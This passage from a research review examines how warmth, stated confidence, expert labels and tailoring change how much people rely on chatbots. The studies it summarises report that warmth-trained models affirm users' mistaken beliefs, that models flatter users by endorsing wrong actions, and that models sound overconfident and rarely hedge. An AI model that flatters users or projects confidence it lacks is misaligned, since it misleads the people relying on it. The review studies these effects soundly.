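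The researchers randomly assigned participants to a neutral or a warm chatbot. To keep the content the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers, adding emojis, emotional words and a friendly closing line. Participants could also search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (log-odds 0.72, p = 0.030). Someone who would otherwise have agreed half the time would agree about 67% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 for the odds ratio.

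Warmth increased agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones (log-odds 0.66, p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because only that one is statistically significant. But the two estimates are too close to suggest that warmth works specifically on errors. Warmth seems to make people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers in general, with little change in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

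Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly, even when the chatbot was wrong (log-odds −0.29, p = 0.35). Each question had four options, so some of the people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer because of its warmth would otherwise have picked a different wrong answer and scored the same.

The experiment may understate the effect of warmth. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. The researchers also excluded people who had agreed with every answer and finished in under five minutes, who may have been among the most reliant. Separately, the participants may not be typical users, because many people dropped out when asked to install the tracking extension.

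### Who checks the answers

Free access to other sources didn't solve the problem, because checking depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 for none. In the statistical model of these visits, variation was very large between people and close to zero between questions. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.92).

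Warmth had no significant effect on checking either. The best predictor was general trust in chatbots. People with more of this trust were much less likely to open other websites. They were also more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right and less likely when it was wrong. However, the researchers measured trust after the questions, so using this chatbot could have influenced the trust scores.

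People who checked the chatbot's answers on more ordinary websites were no more accurate, but those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. The researchers suggest that participants accepted a single source that agreed with the chatbot as enough confirmation. The questions were difficult partly because the web contains plausible wrong answers to them, so a quick search could easily turn up a source that agreed with the chatbot's wrong answer.

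Only seven people mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four counted it against the chatbot and three in its favour. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influenced people without their noticing. The results fit that conclusion, but people often leave out things they were aware of when they explain their decisions.

### The extroverted financial adviser

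*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much-cited example of people trusting a friendly agent that gives worse advice. In its comparison of personalities, 31 people each used two AI advisers based on the same small language model, one with an extroverted, agreeable persona and the other with a conscientious, reserved one. Participants played an investor with particular preferences, discussed four stocks with each adviser, and then ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them.

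The average correlation between these rankings and a financial expert's was 0.12 after participants talked to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after they talked to the conscientious one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Participants were still more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.005).

The evidence is weaker than "trusted more despite worse advice" suggests. The researchers don't report the difference between 0.12 and 0.26 as statistically significant, and a ranking of only four stocks is a noisy measure. Participants did not rate the extroverted adviser significantly higher on competence. They reported more emotional trust in it only in the subset of cases where both advisers had correctly identified most of the investor's preferences (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034), and this was one of fourteen comparisons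 on the questionnaire. The extroverted persona was also designed to be low in conscientiousness, which may explain any decline in the advice better than its friendliness does. The study does show that people can prefer an adviser without getting better decisions from it.

### How training for warmth affects accuracy

Both chatbots in Yazan and colleagues' experiment gave the same answers, but a company that makes its agent warmer can't assume its answers won't change. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to be warmer and then tested their accuracy. The models ranged from a small one with 8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

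The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained the models further on the rewritten replies, a process called fine-tuning. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models seemed warmer.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. These increases are large compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent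 a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might describe coughing as an interesting response to a heart attack.

The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. For example, the user might mention feeling down, or ask for the capital of France and add, "I think the answer is London."

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
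|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's mistaken belief. Compared with the originals, they were least reliable when users were sad or already had a wrong answer in mind. Those users may also be the least likely to notice a mistake.

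Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks to see whether something other than warmth explained the results:

- **General damage from training.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Shorter answers.** The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals. Adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.0.
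- **Any change of style.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.
- **The method of adding warmth.** Telling three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

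The cold training is the most persuasive of these checks, because it used the same conversations and nearly the same procedure but didn't cause the same loss of accuracy. But it doesn't fully isolate friendliness. The study's definition of warmth included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality, so the training may have taught the models to agree with users as well as to be kind to them. The models are also from 2024, and companies now have more elaborate ways of training a persona. The results show that a common way of making a model warmer can make it less accurate, but not that every warm model must be less accurate.

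### When trust rises and accuracy falls

A warm persona can widen the gap between trust and reliability by raising users' trust in the agent and lowering its accuracy. Suppose a user faces the delegation decision from earlier, where doing the task alone is worth 40 and delegating is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds at least 85% of the time. The user knows that the plain agent succeeds 82% of the time. Suppose also that a warm manner raises the user's estimate by six percentage points, and that warmth training lowers the agent's actual success rate by the same amount.

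| Agent | Believed success rate | Actual success rate | User's choice | Value obtained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.82 | 0.82 | Work alone | 40 | 0 |
| Warm manner, same accuracy | 0.88 | 0.82 | Delegate | 28 | 12 |
| Plain manner, lower accuracy | 0.82 | 0.76 | Work alone | 40 | 0 |
| Warm manner, lower accuracy | 0.88 | 0.76 | Delegate | 4 | 36 |

The lower accuracy does no harm by itself, because the user would not have delegated anyway. But once the warm manner has led them to delegate, the same drop in accuracy triples their loss.

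The two effects also combine when users see each answer before accepting it. If the plain agent gives 18 wrong answers in 100, a user who accepts a third of them accepts 6. If the odds of acceptance double, roughly as Yazan and colleagues estimated, the user accepts half the wrong answers, or 9. If the agent also gives 24 wrong answers instead of 18, the user accepts 12. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested no users, and Yazan and colleagues held accuracy fixed, so nobody has yet measured the combined effect in the same people.

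### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which an agent affirms what a user has done. They first tested eleven language models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the community on a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

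The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that took one of these two positions. The table shows how the supportive reply changed people's ratings compared with the critical one.

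| Outcome, on scales of about seven points | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
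| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People trusted the supportive adviser more and were more willing to return to it, even when its advice contradicted the community's judgement. In the imagined conflicts, trusting that advice is close to accepting an error. The live chats were about ambiguous disputes with no outside verdict, so some of those participants may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong.

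Another limitation is that the difference in trust could come from people liking flattery, disliking constant criticism, or both. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the critical AI in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it wasn't impartial either. The experiments had no neutral version because people often read neutral replies as support.

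Tone mattered much less than whose side the reply took. In the first experiment, whether replies sounded like a close friend or a machine made no significant difference to people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. People trusted the supportive reply's integrity less when its tone was friendly. In the second experiment, people trusted replies more when told that a human had written them, but supportive replies influenced them about equally whether they thought the author was a human or an AI.

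Flattery can be hard to recognise because it often sounds balanced. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. According to the preprint, participants called the supportive and critical advisers objective about equally often. In the second experiment, the supportive reply influenced people more when they saw the adviser as more objective.

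Other research links sycophancy to worse judgement. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic conversations made people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident, and Bo and colleagues found that sycophancy impaired performance and learning. In a chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the most successful persuasive strategy.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Meng accepts that the experiments, which also appeared in *Science*, establish a causal link between affirming replies and users' behaviour. In a passage quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on signals from users. If people rate flattering replies more highly, as they did in all three experiments, training a model on those ratings will tend to make it more flattering. OpenAI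 withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic.

The exchange also covered which people to compare the models with. In their response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human comparison is ideal, because users treat AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict, and a friend might take the user's side more or less often than a stranger. The choice of comparison affects how to interpret the 49% figure but not the differences in trust, which come from randomly assigning people to supportive or critical replies.

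### The case for warmth

Warmth can reduce under-reliance. If its effect on right answers is as large as Yazan and colleagues' estimate suggests, it would help people who reject good advice from an accurate agent. Suppose an agent gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a cautious user accepts half of each. Doubling the odds of acceptance would lead the user to accept about 15 more right answers and only about 2 more wrong ones. That is a clear improvement unless accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

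A warm agent may also encourage people to ask more questions. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people sent more messages to the chatbot that was both humanlike and sociable, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from warmth. Yazan and colleagues found no significant increase in messages to their warm chatbot. Their participants had a specific question to answer and received an answer before asking anything, so they had little reason to continue the conversation.

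There is little evidence that people will tell a warm agent more and so get better advice, as supporters of warm agents also argue. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people disclose more to AI than to other people, but that doesn't show that they disclose more to a warm AI than to a neutral one. Students in an earlier interview study found a chatbot easier to approach than a human expert, though this may be more because they didn't feel judged than because of its tone. More disclosure could also lead to more errors if the agent was trained to be warm in the way Ibrahim and colleagues' models were. Those models lost the most accuracy when users said they were sad, and a warm persona could encourage people to share such feelings.

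The best argument for warmth is that a model can be warm without agreeing with the user. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, some participants read a reply that sounded like a close friend but told them they were in the wrong. The friendly tone didn't measurably weaken the criticism's effect on how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They haven't tested whether either approach would preserve accuracy.

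## How do stated confidence and claimed expertise change what people accept?

Unlike warmth, stated confidence can change from one answer to the next, so an agent can warn users about particular answers by sounding doubtful when it is likely to be wrong. People respond very strongly to such wording in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Language models' hedges are often only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

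An agent can express confidence through a hedge that weakens a claim ("I think it's"), a strengthener that reinforces it ("I'm certain it's"), a number ("85% confident"), or a label ("high confidence"). Its interface can also highlight the words or reasoning steps where the model's confidence was lowest. Most often, the agent makes a plain statement and doesn't mention confidence.

### Confident, hedged and plain answers

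In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people to play a trivia game about capital cities with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw a question and only the opening words of Marvin's reply, then chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when the opening was confident and when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When Marvin hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People apparently assume an agent is confident when it doesn't mention its confidence.

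Language models seldom say how confident they are. When nine models available in 2023 answered multiple-choice questions, only about 5% of their answers contained any expression of confidence unless the prompt encouraged one. When it did, the models used strengtheners (wording that conveys certainty) more often than hedges. Of the answers with strengtheners, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged answers, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy.

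Zhou and colleagues trace the lack of hedging to how companies train models on human preferences. They examined a reward model, which scores possible replies during training. It gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to strengtheners and −1.86 to hedges. The people whose ratings it was trained on had also tended to prefer text without hedges.

Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each. This time they saw Marvin's full answers, half of which were wrong, and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

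| Marvin's wording | Good decisions in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always confident when right and hedged when wrong | 97% (all 50 rounds) | 97% (all 50 rounds) |
| Confident about five wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged on five right answers early on | 66% | 98% |

People used reliable wording almost perfectly, although the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove those who weren't trying. Players could hardly have done better than the 76% they scored with the overconfident Marvin. About two thirds of its confident answers in those rounds were right, which implies ten right and five wrong. Someone who relied on every confident answer and looked up every hedged one would have decided well in 15 of the 20 rounds, or 75%. Most of the early errors therefore came from the misleading wording, not from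 a failure to spot bluffing. The wording also had a lasting effect, as people still did worse in the later rounds, when Marvin's wording was reliable again.

The game probably overstates how much wording matters elsewhere, because people had little else to judge by. In the first version they couldn't see the answer at all, and in the later ones few would have known the capital of Vanuatu.

### Hedging in the first person

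Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Those who saw expressions of uncertainty relied less on wrong answers and answered more medical questions correctly, and first-person hedges had a stronger effect than impersonal ones like "there is uncertainty, but". One possible reason is that "I'm not sure" sounds like doubt about this answer, while an impersonal hedge resembles a chatbot's general disclaimer. The word "I" is a humanlike cue, so in this case a humanlike cue made people more careful.

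Hedges could also lead people to reject right answers. Accuracy rose overall in this experiment, so the hedges must have prevented more errors than they caused. An agent that is seldom wrong makes fewer errors for a hedge to prevent, so the same hedge could lower accuracy.

### Why the wording has to track accuracy

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a user accepts 90% of the unhedged answers and 10% of the hedged ones, roughly as people did in the trivia game. The table compares three ways the agent might hedge. Discrimination (d′), introduced earlier, measures how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones.

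| Which answers the agent hedges | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 27 | 0 |
| 35 at random | 43 | 19 | 0 |
| 14 right and 21 wrong | 52 | 10 | 1.1 |

Random hedges make the user accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong. That can still help if errors do serious harm, but a general warning would do the same. The agent in the last row hedges just as often, and the user responds to each hedge in the same way, but the user accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with random hedges because most of the hedges are on wrong answers.

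In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit when wording matches a real model's confidence. They calculated that confidence from the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, which users normally can't see. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did.

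In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations in nine versions, combining low, medium or high confidence with three lengths. Another 179 people read them. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they distinguished better between right and wrong answers. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that their usual wording left out.

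Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. A detailed explanation can therefore raise confidence even if it contains no strengtheners. The experiments used older models and questions chosen to cover a wide range of confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of these questions correctly, so the overestimates would probably be smaller on everyday questions.

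### Do models' hedges match their accuracy?

Researchers have compared how confident models sound with both their internal confidence and whether their answers are right. A model can be confident and wrong, so hedges that match its internal confidence won't flag every error.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question 20 more times. If six of the new answers contradict the original, the model's confidence in it is 0.7. They then scored how closely the certainty of the model's wording matched this confidence, on a scale where always sounding certain earns about 0.5 and a perfect match earns 1. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra scored between 0.52 and 0.57 by default because they almost never hedged. Asking them to express uncertainty raised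 the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged on consistent answers and sounded certain on inconsistent ones.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared how confident models' answers sounded with whether they were correct. They used a program trained on people's interpretations of hedges to give each answer's wording a confidence score. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The table gives results for a set of difficult factual questions.

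| Model | Usual wording | Asked to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

A simple instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's wording about its confidence much more informative but barely changed GPT-5's. When the models gave their confidence as numbers, GPT-5's were more informative, and Claude Sonnet 4's were no better than chance. A company therefore can't assume that a way of stating confidence that works in one agent will work in its own. Some of the improvement from the instruction may come from models declining to answer, which Tao and colleagues counted as zero confidence.

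All of these tests interpret hedges as people do. But a model might give hedges its own meanings, such as using "perhaps" when it is 80% sure, and users could learn those meanings if the model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it.

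Different phrases stood for similar average levels of confidence. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread between phrases was typically about 8% of the mean, so if the mean were 0.80, most phrases would stand for a confidence of roughly 0.74 to 0.86. The confidence a phrase stood for also changed between tasks. A phrase's average on one set of questions predicted GPT-5's confidence in new answers with an error of 0.11 on the same kind of question and 0.26 on other kinds.

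Most models ranked phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether an agent hedges is therefore more informative to users than which hedge it chooses. Among the models tested, larger ones used phrases more consistently but didn't separate them any better. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

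*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026) argued that poor calibration is especially evident in agents that repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, check results or seek help. Users may never see such an agent express doubt. If someone has delegated their whole inbox, the agent has to ask before sending an email it is unsure about, because doubt that appears only in its reasoning won't prevent a mistake.

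### Numbers, labels and highlighted words

More detailed information about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

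| What the uncertainty display covered | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighting words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or changed how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This may be because the scores were poor, since the researchers deliberately kept the overconfidence that current methods produce. Word-level scores can also mislead because they measure the probability of the next word, which can be split between two synonyms that express the same fact, or high for a false name.

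The reasoning-step diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw it checked its answers less. They opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. However, their checking was better targeted, because they searched less when the AI was right than when it was wrong. They were also less confident in their own final answers. If the scores had been accurate, checking less could have saved people effort with no downside. But the scores were unreliable, so people were replacing an independent source with one that shared the model's mistakes.

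The largest experiment found only small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a confidence percentage (85% for high, 30% for low), a list of sources, or sources with confident or doubtful wording. People rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked low confidence 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

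This result differs sharply from that of the trivia game, where a few words reversed most decisions. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people could read the whole answer and judge it for themselves. They saw only one screenshot, so they couldn't compare different levels of confidence, and they gave ratings instead of deciding whether to act. The two results can both be right if stated confidence matters most when users can't evaluate the answer but can see the agent's confidence vary.

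Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Most users don't get this feedback straight away, so the ratings participants gave before feedback are closer to users' situation when they decide.

In interviews, eight AI users also disagreed about what confidence percentages meant. Some took them as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely it followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% would mislead this person into not checking an answer that had a 15% chance of being wrong.

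### The same hedge in different contexts

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a similar trivia game to test whether a hedge always has the same effect. Fifty people played with two agents on the same 30 questions. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one sounded certain the rest of the time and the other sounded doubtful. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57% when they came from the doubtful one. People seem to judge "pretty sure" against how confident the agent usually sounds, so it carries less weight from an agent that is usually certain.

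People also relied on moderately confident answers more often in college mathematics (59%) than in law (50%), perhaps because they think of computers as good at calculation. Two agents could therefore express confidence that matches their accuracy equally well and still produce different amounts of over-reliance. A company has to test hedges on the agent's intended users and tasks, because a list of what each phrase means won't be enough.

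Language also changes how people interpret hedges. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants played the game half in English and half in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language. They relied on confident wording 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese, and they also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so a Japanese "I think" may express politeness as much as doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't make its users safer, because they discounted the hedges.

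Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk that people rely on a confident but wrong answer by multiplying how often people rely on confident wording by how often confident answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives about 7% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and 12% in Japanese (0.79 × 0.15). These estimates are rough because the reliance and error rates come from different sets of questions.

The paper's figures imply considerable under-reliance as well as the over-reliance it describes. In English, 89% of GPT-4o's confident answers were right, and people chose to look up 34% of them. By the same method, they would pass up a right answer about 30% of the time, roughly four times as often as they would accept a wrong one. This caution may be sensible, since looking up a capital city takes little effort. But if a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, as in the first trivia game, people would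 do better to rely on every confident answer from this model.

### Agents that sound too unsure

When an agent hedges on correct answers, people rely on it too little. In Zhou and colleagues' multi-round game, players made more bad decisions in the first 20 rounds with the underconfident Marvin than with the overconfident one. Players with the underconfident Marvin recovered fully once its wording became reliable, so they did better over the whole game. But they had to play all 50 rounds, and users who can leave may never discover that a hesitant agent is good.

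The REL-A.I experiment suggests that many people would stop working with an agent that sounds unsure. Participants rated the unsure agent 2.45 out of 5 for competence and the confident one 3.35. Given the choice between answering another round with the agent or alone, 74% of those with the confident agent chose to keep working with it, compared with 40% for the unsure one. Participants never saw either agent's answers, so they judged competence by how sure the agent sounded. This gives companies a commercial reason to make agents sound confident, and training already biases agents against hedging.

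Warren and colleagues nevertheless suggest that cautious confidence indicators may be preferable for agents that provide information. Their participants lost more trust when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong than when a low-confidence one did. Interviewees found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong one discouraged them from using the system. But the harm goes beyond how people feel about an agent afterwards, because a user who rejects a right answer over a needless hedge also has to do the work themselves.

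How cautious an agent should sound depends on the stakes. In the delegation example, the user does best to rely on the agent when its chance of success is above 85%, or above 55% if failure means only losing the reward. An agent that is 70% likely to be right should discourage reliance in the first case but not in the second. If it says "I'm not sure, but" in both, users will probably rely on it too little for the low-stakes task. Zhou and colleagues similarly propose that agents use different thresholds for sounding certain in different settings. Stating a probability avoids the problem in principle because users can apply their own threshold, but only if the probability is accurate and users know what it means.

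### Does an expert label make an agent more accurate?

A label such as "tax expert" is a claim of confidence that applies equally to every answer. Labels can change how people judge identical content. In a 1996 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, people rated the same news segments more highly on a television labelled as a news specialist than on one labelled as general-purpose.

People also tend to rely more on agents they see as competent. In one part of REL-A.I., 50 people played with two agents that differed only in whether some replies began with a greeting. REL-A.I. grouped participants by how much more or less competent they found the greeting agent, and reliance differed by about 30% between the groups. Perceived competence predicted reliance better than warmth or humanlikeness did. Participants formed these impressions themselves, so the link may not be causal. If it is,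 an expert label should make people accept more of an agent's answers, including the wrong ones.

Trusting an agent more because it is labeled an expert would be reasonable if the label made the agent better, and many people write prompts that tell a model to act as an expert. In 2024, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found that adding a role to the instructions didn't improve accuracy. In 2025, Savir Basil and colleagues tested expert roles on graduate-level questions with six models and also found no consistent benefit. These tests used questions with fixed answers, so a role may still help with the tone, vocabulary or level of detail of longer writing.

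An expert persona could mislead users by changing how an agent writes. If an agent told to act as a tax adviser writes longer explanations in professional language, Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that people will be more confident in its answers even though it makes as many mistakes as before. An expert label is informative only if the company reserves it for agents that do better in that field, such as agents that can consult current tax law and have passed tests on it. Users can't tell this from the label, because a company can give the same one to an agent it has only told to sound like an accountant.

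## Does personalization make people rely on an agent more?

Unlike an expert label, personalization varies from user to user. Some studies find that it raises trust and others that it changes decisions, but it doesn't always do both. The effect depends heavily on what the agent adapts.

### What a tailored answer could tell the user

Greeting a user by name shows only that the agent has access to their account. Matching the user's style or personality may make the answers more pleasant to read, but neither kind of personalization indicates whether the answers are right.

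Explaining something in terms of the user's background can help more. A nurse may follow an argument about flood barriers faster if the agent compares it to triage, and so be more likely to spot a flaw. But an agent can produce an equally good comparison for a bad argument.

Remembering past conversations can improve an agent's answers. If an agent remembers that a user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, it can advise against ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. The user then has a good reason to trust this advice more than a generic answer, but not to trust the agent more on unrelated subjects such as history.

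An agent's agreement with the user is evidence of reliability only if the agent reached its view independently. Suppose a user is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an agent on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right 56% of the time and both are wrong 6% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 56 of 62 cases, or 90%. If the agent instead adopts the user's opinion, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time. A user who can't tell these agents apart may mistake the second agent's agreement for independent confirmation.

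### The flood-barrier experiment

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, who ran the trivia experiment on warmth, also tested tailored explanations in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They gave 407 people in the United Kingdom a fictional scenario about Harborview, a city that wants to build an automated flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

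They then talked to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers wrote the same counterarguments for everyone in advance. For half the participants, the assistant said it would tailor its explanations to their work, studies or hobbies, and used suitable analogies and terms. Separately, half got a warm assistant that praised their questions and used emojis. Afterwards, everyone decided about the budget again and updated their confidence.

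| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Participants' confidence fell by nearly 8 points less when the assistant was only tailored or only warm, after adjusting for their characteristics. When it was both, the fall was not statistically significantly different from that with the neutral, untailored assistant.

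One possible reason is that the analogies diluted the argument. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words added no information about the budget. But tailoring lengthened the warm assistant's answers just as much without making them less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may fit a warm tone and clash with a neutral one, though they didn't test this.

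Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed trust or decisions. Among people who had first approved the budget, 55% of those with a tailored assistant switched to rejection, compared with 59% of those with an untailored one. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect of tailoring runs from 15 percentage points lower to 8 points higher. A large increase in reliance is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a modest one is still possible.

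The experiment also can't show whether anyone relied on the assistant too much or too little. Neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so a switch to rejection could be a mistake or an improvement. The decision had no consequences for participants, and no group reconsidered the budget without an assistant. Each of the assistant's answers ended by encouraging people to re-evaluate the budget, so some may have changed their decision because they felt the researchers expected it.

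### AI literacy and reliance

Participants in the flood-barrier experiment also rated their familiarity with seven AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token". Those who reported more familiarity were more likely to reject the experts' budget after talking to the assistant (standardised coefficient 0.18, p = 0.008). Yet they trusted the assistant's competence less (−0.14, p = 0.036).

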